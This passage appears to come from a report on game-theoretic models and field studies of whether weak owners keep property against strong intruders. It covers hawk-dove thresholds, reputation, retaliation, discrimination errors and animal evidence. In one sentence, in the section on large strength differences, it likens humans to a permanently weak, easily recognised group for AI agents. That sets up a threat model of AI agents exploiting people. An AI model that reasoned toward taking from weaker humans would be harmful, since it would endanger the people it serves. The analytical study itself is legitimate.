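The threshold depends on the assumption that the owner will fight. In *Punish the thief*, Hinsch and Komdeur (2017) instead model theft as a sequence in which the intruder either leaves or attacks, and an owner that sees an attack then chooses whether to fight back or abandon the resource.

An owner that fights back wins with probability 1 − x, so it can expect (1 − x)V − xC. If it leaves, it gets 0. Fighting back pays only if

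V/C > x/(1 − x).

This is a rearranged form of the inequality under which both animals always escalate in Maynard Smith and Parker's analysis. They did not use it to test a threat, because contestants in their game choose without seeing each other's move. Hinsch and Komdeur do not state it in this form, but it follows from applying their question to hawk-dove payoffs.

If V and C are the same for both sides, this conflicts with deterrence. The intruder retreats only if C/V is greater than x/(1 − x), and the owner fights back only if V/C is greater than x/(1 − x). When the intruder is at least as strong as the owner, x/(1 − x) is at least 1, so the two conditions cannot both hold, because C/V and V/C cannot both be greater than 1. With V at 10 and C at 20, an intruder and an owner of equal strength would each expect to lose 5 in a fight, so an owner that has already been attacked does better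 to leave.

A fight is far worse for a weak owner than for the intruder. Suppose the intruder's chance of winning (x) is 0.9, the value of the resource (V) is 10, and the harm from losing a fight (C) is 100. If the owner is certain to resist, the intruder's expected payoff is 9 − 10 = −1, so it should stay away. The owner's expected payoff from fighting back is 1 − 90 = −89, so an owner that threatens to fight is threatening to lose 89 to make the intruder lose 1.

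Both conditions can hold if the owner is stronger. If an intruder has a 25% chance of winning, it should stay away when C is more than a third of V, and the owner should fight back when C is less than three times V. Between those limits, the threat of a fight deters the intruder and the owner has reason to carry it out, so a strong owner's defence is believable without a convention.

A weak owner can also satisfy both conditions if it has much more at stake than the intruder. At x = 0.9, C/V for the intruder and V/C for the owner must both exceed 9. Suppose the resource is worth 10 to the intruder and 200 to the owner, and the intruder would lose 100 if defeated and the owner 20. The intruder then expects −1 from attacking, and the owner expects 20 − 18 = 2 from fighting back. An animal guarding its only brood near the end of its life might be in roughly this position, with a great deal to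 lose by leaving and little future to risk. Here the desperado effect works for the owner, which is protected by the difference in stakes and not by having arrived first. At x = 0.99 both ratios would have to exceed 99, and an owner with no chance of winning would not gain by fighting at any stakes.

### Why the simple game hides the problem

In the usual hawk-dove table, each contestant picks Hawk or Dove before it knows what the other will do. In a Bourgeois population every intruder retreats, so Hawk is the owner's better choice however weak it is. The owner never has to fight, so Hawk is still better whether a fight would lower its payoff by 5 or by 89.

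In the sequential version, an owner can also keep the resource as long as nobody attacks and leave if somebody does. In a population where nobody attacks, this owner does exactly as well as one that would fight. The two also do equally well against others that would leave, since those do not attack either. So neither clause of the ESS definition favours the owner that would fight, and owners that would leave can become more common by chance.

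The share of owners that can give way before attacking becomes worthwhile depends on how strong the intruders are. Suppose V is 10 and C is 100. If intruders and owners are equally strong, attacking is worthwhile only when more than about 82% of owners would leave without a fight. If intruders have a 90% chance of winning, that threshold falls to a little over 9%, because an intruder loses little on average by attacking an owner that resists.

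In many contests the owner acts first, as when a swallowtail butterfly challenges a stranger that arrives on its hilltop. Attacking first helps a weak owner only to the extent that it commits the owner to continue. If the owner has begun an all-out fight that it cannot break off, the intruder must decide whether to fight or leave, and the original threshold is again the only condition. But an owner that can still retreat after the intruder hits back faces the same choice as before.

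### Defences that nobody tests

Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, gave the name "reserve strategy" to what an animal would do if it had to fight. They modelled a contest won by whichever side persists longer. A convention can hold in such a contest only if the side that normally wins is prepared to persist long enough to deter a challenge. But as long as every animal follows the convention, none uses its reserve strategy, so natural selection cannot maintain the strategy and it drifts.

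Suppose a territory is worth 10 to its owner and 20 to an intruder, and that both lose equally by waiting. To keep the intruder out, the owner must be ready to wait until it has lost more than 20. The owner loses nothing by being ready unless an intruder tests it, in which case it may lose 20 defending a territory worth 10.

Parker and Rubenstein allowed for occasional animals that fight when the convention calls for retreat, because of a mutation or because they mistake their role. Even these rare fights let selection act on the reserve strategy, adjusting it to a level at which only the commonsense convention can be stable. Under that convention, the weaker side retreats if the two differ only in fighting ability, and the side that values the resource less retreats if they differ only in how much they value it.

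Real contestants may differ in both, so Parker and Rubenstein also worked out how the two differences combine. Let V be what the resource is worth to a contestant and K the contestant's rate of loss during the contest. V/K is then how long the contestant could persist before its losses equalled V. In their model, the side with the larger V/K fights and the other retreats. An owner that values a territory at 30 and loses 3 per minute has a ratio of 10. An intruder that values it at 10 but loses only 0.5 per minute has a ratio of 20, so the owner retreats. The owner would win if the territory were worth more than 60 to it.

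The result still allows "owner wins" to settle contests as a convention if the two sides are fairly similar, owners tend to have the higher ratio, and an individual cannot tell when it is an exception. A weak owner would then be protected because the intruder could not tell it was weak, as in the earlier case where most owners were strong and nobody could pick out the weak ones.

Parker and Rubenstein's claim that only one rule is stable depends on their assumptions about information. In *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, Nalebuff and Riley (1985) studied endurance contests in which each side has private information, such as how hungry it is. They found that these contests generally have a continuum of asymmetric equilibria, in which the two sides behave differently. Private information can therefore allow many conventions, whereas occasional mistakes by animals that can judge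 their roles tend to remove the paradoxical ones.

### Selten's test for contests in stages

Selten (1983), in *Evolutionary stability in extensive two-person games*, approached the same difficulty by extending the definition of an ESS to games in which players move in sequence and respond to what they have seen. The old definition could not be carried over directly, because some models of animal conflict with a plausible solution had no ESS. Heller (2014), in *Stability and Trembles in Extensive-form Games*, explains that the trouble comes from strategies that differ only in situations that never arise. These strategies earn the same payoffs, so none can be strictly better than the others. Fighting if challenged and leaving if challenged are two such strategies for an owner that is never challenged.

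Selten's solution was to assume that players occasionally make mistakes, so that every situation sometimes arises. A limit ESS is a strategy that the ESSs of games with such mistakes approach as the probability of a mistake shrinks towards zero.

Bourgeois fails this test in the sequential contest between equals, with V at 10 and C at 20. When an intruder attacks by mistake, however rarely that happens, an owner that fights back averages −5 and an owner that leaves gets 0. Selection therefore favours leaving, and once owners leave, intruders do better by attacking on purpose. In the limit ESS, the intruder attacks and the owner gives way. Respect between equals is therefore stable only if the owner is committed to fighting, has more to lose than the intruder, or gains some later benefit from fighting. The simple game assumes such a condition without stating it.

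A limit ESS is not always a safe prediction either. Heller constructs a game in which almost any small disturbance moves the population away from one. This can happen because Selten's definition allows mutants to be arbitrarily rare compared with mistakes by ordinary players. A strategy can then qualify by doing well against those mistakes, even though a mutant would replace it if mistakes were rarer than mutants. Heller proposes a stricter definition that avoids this, and notes that the limit ESSs in earlier applications also satisfy it. In the ownership contest, any positive rate of mistaken attacks makes leaving better for the owner than fighting back, so the threat to fight back fails even if Heller's objection is accepted.

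### When a reputation makes defence worthwhile

Fighting back can benefit an owner in the long run if it discourages later attacks. Hinsch and Komdeur begin with owners that get no such benefit. In their model, a thief can take some of an owner's resources or look for food elsewhere, and the owner can defend itself. Defence then spreads only if the owner would lose more to the theft it prevents than it loses by fighting, so selection always removes defence that prevents no theft.

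They then let intruders learn how aggressive each owner is. Intruders avoid owners that fight often, so those owners suffer fewer thefts and aggression becomes more worthwhile. Differences between owners also make learning worthwhile for intruders. Caution in intruders and aggression in owners can therefore strengthen each other until theft becomes rare.

Hinsch and Komdeur tested the argument by simulating 1,000 individuals, half with territories and half without, over 20,000 generations. At the start, owners did not defend their territories and intruders were not cautious. Each intruder could visit 20 territories and kept track of how often each owner had attacked it. When intruders could not adjust their behaviour to what they had learned, owners evolved to defend only if fights did little harm. When intruders could adjust, defence became common as a form of punishment, even if fights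 did serious harm and even if beating an intruder did not reduce what it took.

This answers the objection about credibility, but only for some weak owners. In the simulation, the owner and the intruder were equally likely to win a fight. When Hinsch and Komdeur kept the intruder's penalty for fighting fixed and made the owner's high, ownership failed to evolve unless the penalty for learning was low. Ownership recovered when they made a tenth of the population tough, with a fighting penalty only a fifth of everyone else's, because the greater variety among owners gave intruders more reason to be cautious.

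The owner must also survive to benefit from its reputation. The model covers resources that owner and thief can share, such as the food on a territory, and an owner that suffers a theft keeps its territory and can fight again. It does not cover the loss of the whole territory. In the earlier example, where a weak owner lost 89 by fighting back to protect something worth 10, the owner would have to scare off nine later intruders to make up for a single fight, which it cannot do if it dies in the fight or loses everything.

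The mechanism also works only if defence affects the thief. In Hinsch and Komdeur's equations, intruders become cautious because an attack by the owner reduces what they take or harms them. If it does neither, intruders gain as much by stealing from the most aggressive owner as from the most passive, and have no reason to distinguish between them. A reputation can make intruders believe an owner will attack even at its own expense, but it doesn't help if the owner is too weak to harm them.

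### Taking something back

An owner that cannot win at the disputed place might still retaliate elsewhere by taking something that belongs to the taker. Hare, Reeve and Blossey (2016) modelled such a strategy, called Restraint With Retaliation, in *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership*. They used a version of the tug-of-war game, in which contestants compete over shares of a resource. In their model, both sides have equal fighting ability but can differ in how much they already hold. Respect for possession is evolutionarily stable there when the ratio between their holdings is fairly low, but not when it is sufficiently high.

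If two neighbours each hold 10, one that takes the other's 10 stands to lose its own 10 in return. If one holds 100 and the other holds 1, the poorer neighbour has almost nothing to lose, so the threat of retaliation barely restrains it. A threat to take something in return is also more credible than a threat to mount a defence that would leave the owner worse off, because the owner gains by carrying it out.

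Hare and colleagues assume equal fighting ability, which leaves out the weak owners for whom the question is hardest. Suppose a strong taker gains 10, and the weak owner has a 10% chance of taking whatever the taker has exposed in return. The taker must have more than 100 exposed before the expected loss outweighs the gain. A rich taker might have that much exposed, so the taker's wealth could help a weak owner who can reach it. If the owner has no chance of taking anything, the size of the taker's holdings makes no difference.

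## Why would the strong not respect only each other's property?

An owner that can't repel an intruder or take anything back could still keep what it holds if strong animals left every owner alone without checking which ones could fight. But a strong animal might do better by leaving alone only the owners that could hurt it. Whether it would do better depends on how animals settle contests in which the intruder is the better fighter.

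### When the owner is not the stronger

The German biologist Peter Hammerstein studied such contests in a working paper, *The role of asymmetries in animal contests* (1979), and in a 1981 article. In his model, contestants differ in ownership, which affects neither the payoffs nor the odds of winning, and in size, which improves the larger animal's odds. In *A game model for dominance relations among group-living animals* (1998), Matsumura and Kobayashi adopted his definitions and worked out which rules are stable when both animals know exactly how likely each is to win.

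In their formulas, when V is 10 and C is 50, the rule "the owner keeps it" is stable as long as the intruder's chance of winning a fight is below five-sixths, or about 83% (the same threshold, C/V > x/(1 − x)). The rule "the intruder takes it" is stable as long as that chance is above one-sixth. Between these limits either rule can hold, and Matsumura and Kobayashi suggest that which one does may depend on the population's history. Above 83%, ownership can no longer settle the contest in favor of a weaker owner.

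An animal can therefore keep its position for some time after its strength declines. Matsumura and Kobayashi describe a dominant animal that ages until its rival would win more than half of their fights. The rival still gives way, because the risk of injury outweighs what it would gain. They conclude that the dominant animal will inevitably lose its position if it becomes much weaker.

Everyone in this model knows everyone else's strength, so each kind of pairing is a separate game with its own stable rule. Matsumura and Kobayashi make this point about resources, noting that the same animals may always fight over mates but settle disputes over food without fighting. The same logic applies to opponents. A population can respect ownership between equals and disregard it when the owner is helpless, without weakening the respect between equals.

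A weak owner that values the resource highly may still have to fight for it. In the earlier example, where the resource was worth 10 to the intruder and 200 to the owner, the intruder stayed away because it would lose 100 if defeated. If it would lose only 20, it expects a net gain of 7 from attacking an owner that resists. The owner still gains by resisting, so both will fight, and the intruder will win nine times in ten. In the model, whether respect for the owner is stable depends only on the intruder's stakes and its odds of winning.

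A weak owner may be safer if it gives up part of what it has. Matsumura and Kobayashi include a strategy that shares the resource but fights back if attacked. With V at 10 and C at 50, sharing is stable until the intruder's chance of winning reaches about 92%, compared with 83% when the owner keeps everything, because an intruder that already gets half has less to gain by fighting. An owner with no chance of winning still cannot secure even half. Sharing is also easier to disrupt. Once enough of the stronger animals attack, the weaker ones do better to give way.

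### From respect for ownership to respect for strength

Eshel and Sansone (2001), in *Multiple asymmetry and concord resolutions of a conflict*, studied a population whose members differ in size and in whether they own a territory, and in which only owners breed. Owners can keep priority there despite differences in size. Priority for the stronger begins to replace it under these conditions:

- fewer territories are available;
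- potential intruders have shorter lives ahead of them;
- losing a fight does less harm;
- owners live longer.

Eshel and Sansone combine these influences into one number, the concord coefficient. As it falls, strength increasingly decides who gets a territory, until at a critical value the only stable rule gives priority to the stronger animal. Below that value, no rule of priority is stable and animals sometimes have to fight. The first fights break out among low-ranking animals.

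Weak owners therefore lose their protection while the population is still settling disputes without fighting. The result also qualifies Grafen's argument that a fixed difference in size cannot settle contests if only winners breed, since size can settle them until the losers' prospects become bad enough that they fight. Morrell's doctoral thesis, *Ownership Conflicts and Their Resolution* (2004), notes that a weak animal without a territory is in a desperate position under either kind of respect.

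A strong animal may also leave a weak one alone because it can easily get the same thing elsewhere. Morrell, Lindström and Ruxton (2005), in *Why are small males aggressive?*, modelled a larger and a smaller animal contesting a resource that neither owns. Each can attack, display but fight back if attacked, or retreat and perhaps find a similar resource that nobody else wants. If such resources are scarce and the smaller animal's chance of winning is only slightly below one half, both attack. If such resources are plentiful, the larger animal may leave.

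Morrell gives the exact conditions in the thesis version of the model. In her example, the effort of a display is equivalent to a tenth of the resource's value. A larger animal that would win seven contests in ten then does better to leave if it has more than a 60% chance of finding another resource. If it is certain to win, that chance must exceed 90%, and leaving can still be better because even a certain victory takes some effort. The opposite outcome, in which the smaller animal leaves, is also stable under these conditions and many others. Plentiful alternatives therefore allow a helpless owner to keep its property but do not ensure that it will.

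### Taking only from the helpless

Weak owners are most at risk from a discriminating strategy, whose rule is "respect owners who can fight, take from those who cannot". An animal with this strategy behaves like a Bourgeois player when it is the owner, but as an intruder it first judges whether the owner could fight back. *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Grewal, Hall and colleagues, 2018) describes a related strategy, "Conditional Hawk", which attacks smaller opponents and gives way to larger ones. Conditional Hawk ignores ownership, whereas a discriminating player still lets ownership settle contests between equals.

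Male dung flies behave somewhat like this. A male guards his female while she lays eggs, and other males sometimes try to take her. In *Dung fly struggles*, Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker found that the attacker is almost always larger than the guard, and that males adjust their behaviour to their size relative to their opponent's.

A discriminating intruder's success depends on how often it misjudges owners. As an illustration that does not come from a published model, let V be 10 and C be 50. Suppose one owner in ten is helpless, and the rest are as strong as the intruder and always defend themselves. Let e be the probability that the intruder misjudges an owner, whether the owner is strong or helpless.

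A Bourgeois intruder always retreats and gets 0. A discriminating intruder attacks only owners it judges to be helpless. It gains 10 if the owner is helpless, but loses 20 on average if the owner is strong, because it is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 50. If a tenth of owners are helpless and the intruder misjudges either kind with probability e, its expected gain per owner it meets is (1 − e) × 0.1 × 10, or 1 − e, and its expected loss is e × 0.9 × 20, or 18e. It therefore does better than Bourgeois if e is below 1/19, or about 5%.

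If w is the share of owners who are helpless, the general condition is

e < wV / [wV + (1 − w)(C − V)/2].

The table shows the error rate below which discrimination pays when V is 10.

| Share of owners who are helpless | C = 20 | C = 50 | C = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 18% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 46% | 18% | 4.3% |

Helpless owners are safer when strong owners are more dangerous, because an intruder who mistakes a strong owner for a helpless one is then likely to be hurt more badly. They are also safer when they are rare, because an intruder has fewer chances to gain by correctly identifying one.

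The discriminating strategy can spread even if it leaves the average animal worse off. Suppose intruders misjudge 2% of owners. A discriminating intruder gains 0.62 per contest. If every intruder discriminated, owners would lose an average of 1.52 per contest, partly through theft and partly through mistaken attacks on strong owners. Animals that spent half their contests in each role would average 4.55 instead of the 5 they get under Bourgeois. But an intruder that chose not to attack would give up its own 0.62 and would not stop other intruders from attacking. This is true even if every animal will be a helpless owner at some point, unless others remember what it did and treat it accordingly.

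### Being hard to tell from the strong

If intruders cannot tell helpless owners from strong ones, the risk of attacking a strong owner protects the helpless too. In the example, an intruder that attacked owners at random would lose 17 per attack on average. The protection lasts as long as fewer than two-thirds of owners are helpless, because above that share an intruder gains by attacking any owner it meets.

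The 5% threshold makes discrimination look harder than it is, because it is based on equal error rates for strong and helpless owners. A cautious intruder can attack only owners that show a clear sign of weakness. Suppose 30% of helpless owners limp, but only 1% of strong ones do. An intruder that attacks only limping owners misjudges about 8% of the owners it meets, mostly by sparing helpless ones that don't limp. Per owner it meets, it still gains 0.30 from attacking helpless owners and loses only 0.18 from attacking strong ones. In this example, attacking owners that show a sign of weakness is worthwhile if the sign is more than 18 times as common among helpless owners as among strong ones. Helpless owners that don't show the sign remain safe.

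Weak owners can try to stop an intruder from assessing their strength. Svensson, Lehtonen and Wong (2012), in *A High Aggression Strategy for Smaller Males*, placed male intruders near nest-holding desert gobies, a small Australian fish. Smaller residents attacked sooner and more intensely than larger ones, whatever the intruder's size. Svensson and colleagues suggest that small males may benefit from attacking before the intruder can assess them, if intruders are more likely to flee than to retaliate. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not show that small males attacked to conceal their weakness.

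Strong owners have the opposite interest. When intruders misjudge 2% of owners, each strong owner loses an average of 0.6 per contest to mistaken attacks, which it can reduce by making its strength obvious. Red deer stags do so by roaring. As Grewal and colleagues explain, a stag roars with the same muscles it uses in fighting, so a high rate of roaring is good evidence of fighting ability. A weak stag cannot easily copy it. If all strong owners protect themselves by advertising their strength, they also expose the helpless, because any owner that does not advertise must be weak.

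Intruders also gain from improving their judgement. In the example, once their error rate is below the threshold, each percentage point they cut from it gains them another 0.19 per contest. Above the threshold, a small improvement gains them nothing because they would still do best to leave every owner alone. Respect for weak owners could therefore last a long time while intruders are poor judges, then decline quickly once they judge well enough to gain from discriminating.

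Large differences in strength are usually the easiest to see. In *Size-Dependent Agonistic Interaction Patterns in Juvenile Male Swimming Crabs (Portunus trituberculatus)*, the least intense encounters were most common when a very large crab met a small one, and smaller crabs tended to avoid larger rivals. If members of a group are always weak and easy to tell apart from everyone else, as humans might be for AI agents that can distinguish people from other agents, an intruder will hardly ever misjudge them, so concealment gives them almost no protection.

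### Being too few to be worth sorting out

An intruder may need time or effort to judge whether an owner can fight back, and if few owners are helpless, the search may not be worth it. Even an intruder that never makes a mistake gains on average only 1 per owner inspected when one owner in ten is helpless, and 0.1 when one in a hundred is. If the time and effort of each inspection outweigh that gain, the intruder should stop inspecting owners, which leaves the helpless safe.

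Being rare protects helpless owners less if they own a lot. If one owner in a hundred is helpless but holds something worth 100, the expected gain from an inspection is again 1. A small group with valuable property can be as attractive a target as a group ten times its size with ordinary property.

Rarity also offers little protection to a group that intruders recognise at a glance, because they don't have to inspect each member and can apply what they learn about one to the rest. Suppose an intruder meets an unfamiliar group and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its members are helpless. If it expected to meet only one member, it should not attack, because it would lose 17 on average. But if a successful attack would show that it can safely take from all of them, one test attack is worthwhile if it expects to meet at least 19 members.

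Grewal and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why animals in newly formed groups fight a lot at first and much less later. An animal that wrongly accepts a low rank may lose many future resources, so it is worth risking a few real fights to find out who is stronger. They assume that strength stays fairly constant, since otherwise the animals would have to keep testing one another. A permanently weak group meets this condition, so an intruder that has tested it once will not need to do so again.

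### A cost that someone else imposes

A third party can protect a helpless owner by punishing anyone who takes the owner's property. If an intruder never misjudges whether an owner can fight back, the expected punishment for taking something worth 10 must be more than 10 to deter the theft. If third parties punish only one theft in four, each punishment must be greater than 40.

Punishment can be less severe if intruders sometimes attack a strong owner by mistake, because that risk also deters them. In the example with a 2% error rate, an expected penalty of about 6.4 is enough. As the intruder's judgement improves, the risk shrinks and the penalty has to rise towards 10. For a group that everyone recognises as permanently weak, punishment has to provide nearly all of the deterrence.

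This protection does not require the owner to be strong or look strong, so it can work even for a group that is both weak and easy to recognise. But someone has to be able and willing to punish the taker. Strong owners have a reason to do so as long as discriminating intruders sometimes mistake them for weak ones. Ending these mistaken attacks would save each strong owner 0.6 per contest at an error rate of 2%, but only 0.03 at 0.1%. As intruders get better at recognising the helpless, their thefts threaten everyone else less, so strong owners have less reason to punish them to protect their own property.

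## What do animals do when the owner is the weaker party?

In the models, a strong intruder spares a weak owner only if it cannot see the weakness, has little to gain, or would suffer for the theft in some other way. Owners may win contests simply because they are better fighters, so testing this on animals requires contests in which the owner is the weaker party. Biologists learned this from a butterfly that had seemed to be the clearest case of a pure convention in nature.

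### The speckled wood butterfly

In the summer of 1976 the zoologist Nick Davies spent five weeks watching male speckled wood butterflies in a wood near Oxford. Sridhar (2018) interviewed him about the work in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. Some males perched in sunlit patches on the woodland floor, where they met more females than the males patrolling the canopy did. When a canopy male came down into an occupied patch, he and the owner briefly flew in a spiral together, and the intruder retreated within seconds.

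Davies first removed owners, and a newcomer settled in every patch he emptied, so intruders did want the territories. He then netted an owner, waited for a newcomer to settle, and released the old owner. The newcomer won every time, even if it had held the patch for only a minute or two and the old owner had held it for hours. If the stronger male always won, some of the old owners should have regained their patches. In five cases Davies also slipped a second male into an occupied patch unnoticed. When the two males met, they fought much harder than usual, as did the swallowtails that had both occupied the same hilltop.

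Theorists welcomed the result, which Davies published in 1978 under a title ending "the resident always wins". He now thinks he accepted their interpretation too quickly. Time in the net may have weakened the old owners. He had tried to check for this by releasing some of them onto empty patches, which they quickly reoccupied. But reoccupying an empty patch is easier than beating a rival.

Other researchers later found that residents do not always win. *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (Wickman and Wiklund, 1983) reports filmed encounters in which males fought aggressively over sunspots, for an average of 50 and 85 seconds in the first two days and for less time later. The review *Game theory in biology* also describes field observations of owners that returned to a sunspot and found another male there. The returning owner typically won the patch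 back after an aerial contest, the opposite of what happened when Davies used a net.

One proposed explanation was that a male sitting in the sun warms up while a male in a net may cool down, and a warm butterfly may fly better. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, ruled this out in a series of experiments on two populations and also concluded that residency is not an arbitrary cue in this species. Their results suggest that naturally more aggressive males accumulate as residents, and that each win makes a male more likely to win again. A later study, *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly*, supports part of this. In contests between inexperienced males with no clear owner, the more active male was more likely to win, while age and body form made little difference.

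The butterfly may therefore not respect ownership at all. In Kemp and Wiklund's experiments, contests always began immediately. Kokko and colleagues interpret this to mean that every intruder is willing to fight, and that residents win because the best fighters have become residents. On this interpretation, a weak male that happened to occupy a sunspot would gain nothing from owning it once a rival challenged him.

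Davies still thinks that the intruders he watched gave up quickly because a sunspot was not worth a long fight. Vacancies were common, and most canopy males eventually got a sunspot. His explanation agrees with Grafen's reason for naming the same species as a possible case of Bourgeois. It also limits what we can learn about weak owners from these butterflies, since the prize was small and the losers had a good chance of getting a sunspot later.

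The harm from losing was probably small too. The review *Agonistic display or courtship behavior* reports that male butterflies circle and chase each other, without any apparent physical attack, until one leaves. Such a contest takes time and energy, but it seems to carry little of the risk of serious injury that makes an intruder retreat in the hawk-dove game.

### Why counting fights misleads

How well ownership appears to protect weak owners can depend heavily on which encounters a researcher counts. The cichlid study described earlier counted only fights, which left out 95% of encounters. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 encounters end with the intruder leaving and the other 50 lead to fights, of which intruders win 30. Owners then lose 60% of fights but keep their territory in 97% of encounters.

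However, an average over all encounters can hide the danger to weak owners. Suppose that 100 of those 1,000 encounters involve a weak owner and that intruders fight only in those. Owners would still keep their territory in 97% of encounters overall, but weak owners would lose theirs in 30% of their encounters and strong owners never would.

The most useful statistic would be how often a strong intruder meets a weak owner, wants what it has, and leaves anyway, but few studies measure this. Most of the evidence comes from encounters that became contests, which probably involve weak owners more often than encounters in general do.

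### When the owner is smaller

The dung flies described earlier show this bias. The attacker is almost always larger than the male guarding the female, presumably because smaller males seldom attack. Yet Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker found that only 20–25% of struggles ended with the attacker taking her.

They give two reasons why the guard usually holds on. He already has a grip on the female, which may give him an advantage. She is also worth more to him on average than to the attacker, because her value depends mainly on how many eggs she still has to lay. Guards persisted longer early in the guarding period, when more eggs remained. Attackers persisted equally long however many eggs she had left, so they apparently could not judge the number.

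Strength still mattered, since attackers gave up sooner when the guard was larger relative to them, and takeovers were more common when the female was large relative to the guard. But a guard who is smaller than his attacker still wins three or four struggles out of five, because his grip and persistence more than make up for his size, so he is not necessarily a weak owner in the sense used here. Nor do dung flies show respect for ownership, because the large males do attack and most of them fail.

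The jumping spider *Phidippus clarus* provides a better comparison, because researchers know that body size is important when two males fight and neither is an owner. Males also live with and defend females that have not yet mated. Kasumovic, Mason and colleagues (2011) studied contests between these males and intruders in *The relative importance of RHP and resource quality in contests*. Owners had a substantial advantage, and ownership predicted the winner better than size did.

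Strength also mattered to these spiders, as intruders gave up faster against larger owners. When an intruder won, the owner had kept fighting until he was exhausted. An intruder therefore could not expect even a small owner to leave when attacked. These contests do not show whether intruders would also spare an owner who could not resist.

In other species, owners lose their advantage once the contestants differ more than slightly in size. The best-known case is the desert spider *Agelenopsis aperta*, which builds funnel-shaped webs. Hammerstein and Riechert (1988) analysed its territorial contests in two populations from different habitats, and Kokko and colleagues cite the work as evidence that behaviour changes with the payoffs. They also list *Agelenopsis* among the species in which ownership decides contests only when the two contestants are close in size.

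*Agelenopsis* is not unusual. Kokko and colleagues tabulated about a hundred results from studies that examined both ownership and fighting ability. They attached the same qualification to 14 of these results, including some for red squirrels, sticklebacks, wall lizards and a hermit crab. Only fighting ability affected the outcome in roughly a fifth of the results, and only ownership did in another fifth. Most of the studies that compared the two concluded that fighting ability had the stronger influence.

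The results in which only ownership mattered don't clearly show that ownership protects the weak, because researchers usually measure fighting ability by body size, and size may matter little in some contests. If a larger damselfly fights no better than a smaller one, the smaller one is not the weaker party. Ownership can also directly improve an animal's ability to fight. A crab or goby inside a burrow has an advantage over one trying to get in, but might lose to the same opponent in the open.

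Experiments that assign both size and ownership avoid some of these problems. Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012) did this with the tawny dragon, an Australian lizard, in *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*. Size, residency and starting the fight all affected who won, and residency was the best predictor of which lizard started it. Ownership may therefore help a smaller lizard partly by making it more likely to attack first.

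The length of ownership can matter as well. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed resident pairs, let replacement pairs move in, and then released the original residents. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win. Under the simple convention, a few minutes of possession should count as much as a few days. A better explanation is that a territory becomes more valuable to birds as they get to know it.

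These contests were longer and more likely to involve physical fighting than ordinary contests between residents and intruders. Fighting was most intense after an intermediate period of replacement and milder after a shorter or longer one. This would make sense if both pairs had a strong claim after an intermediate period, but one pair clearly had more to lose after a short or long one.

### An owner that cannot fight at all

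Mantis shrimps come closer to the case of an owner that cannot fight back. They live in cavities in coral rubble, and a resident often defends its cavity by displaying a pair of claw-like appendages. After moulting, a mantis shrimp is too weak to fight at all. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams, American Scientist, 1998) describes contests that Adams and Roy Caldwell observed in *Gonodactylus bredini*. Newly moulted residents threatened intruders more often than residents between moults did, and the threats often drove away much stronger animals.

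An intruder would almost certainly win a fight against a recently moulted owner, but the owner still often keeps its home. This is because the intruder cannot see whether a resident has recently moulted, and most residents can carry out their threats.

Bluffing still needs an explanation, because it would stop working if every animal did it. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams built a model in which a resident that threatens is more exposed to injury if a stronger intruder attacks anyway. In the model's stable outcome, the strongest and weakest residents threaten, and those in between do not. The strongest are unlikely to meet an intruder that can hurt them. The weakest would lose to almost any intruder, so they gain the most when a threat makes one leave. Residents of middling strength could win some fights without threatening, so the added risk of injury is not worth it for them.

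Hidden weakness doesn't protect an owner if the contest reveals it. A weak mantis shrimp, for example, is safe only if the intruder leaves before testing it. Male damselflies store their fat internally, where a rival cannot see it, and the fatter male usually has more endurance. The fatter male won 86% of staged territorial contests. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams suggest that the males may not assess each other. If each is prepared to use up a similar share of its reserves, the thinner one reaches its limit first.

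### When dominant primates hold back

Researchers can often tell which of two monkeys or apes is dominant before giving one of them something valuable. If they give it to the subordinate and the dominant animal doesn't take it, a difference in fighting ability is unlikely to be the reason. Brosnan (2011), in *Property in non-human primates*, reviews the main experiments and finds that several species respect possession, even when the possessor is the subordinate.

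Kummer and Cords studied whether dominant long-tailed macaques respect a subordinate's possession by varying what the subordinate held. The dominant macaques generally respected possession if the subordinate could carry the object away. They typically took control of the object if it was tethered to the floor, even while the subordinate was holding it, or if it had a long string trailing beyond the subordinate's immediate surroundings. Sitting near an object without holding it gave the subordinate no protection either.

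These conditions fit a convention in which only portable objects count as possessions. They also fit a simpler explanation, that dominant monkeys are less likely to take an object when taking it requires more effort and risk. A dominant monkey has to chase or grapple with a subordinate that can run off with the object, but it can wait beside a tethered object, or pull on a string without coming within reach of the owner's teeth. The experiment shows which cues matter but does not distinguish between these explanations.

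Support from other monkeys may also deter challengers. Macaques challenged older possessors more often, and older monkeys are less likely to scream and so attract help. Kummer and Cords took this as evidence that third parties uphold possession. If they are right, a subordinate macaque is less weak than it looks, because its allies may confront a dominant attacker.

Hamadryas baboons have a broader idea of possession. Sigg and Falett found that a baboon only had to be near an object for others to respect its possession, and in some cases the memory of earlier possession may have been enough. Brosnan suggests that this reflects their social life, in which a male's most valuable possessions are the females of his harem, who stay close to him without being physically held.

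Kummer's experiment with swapped males showed that ownership of a female could outweigh any difference in strength between two males. In further tests in a colony of six males and six females, the rival's restraint did not depend on how much either male preferred the female. Middle- and low-ranking rivals held back more when the female strongly preferred the male she was with, but the two highest-ranking males did not.

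A female who prefers her current partner is less worth taking, because a new male would have to herd her and might still lose her. This can deter even a rival that is certain to win the fight, but only because the female can make herself difficult to keep, which food cannot do. The behaviour of the top two males also suggests that the strongest animals are the least likely to respect ownership, although two males are far too few to establish this.

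Chimpanzees sometimes keep meat in the presence of the highest-ranking male. The primatologist Jane Goodall suggested that a low-ranking chimpanzee may keep a carcass after a hunt because it is so strongly motivated to hold on to the meat. In this report's terms, it has more at stake and will resist. Other researchers propose that high-ranking primates leave food with subordinates to keep them as grooming or mating partners. A dominant animal that needs a subordinate's cooperation later has a reason not to rob it, even if the robbery would be easy.

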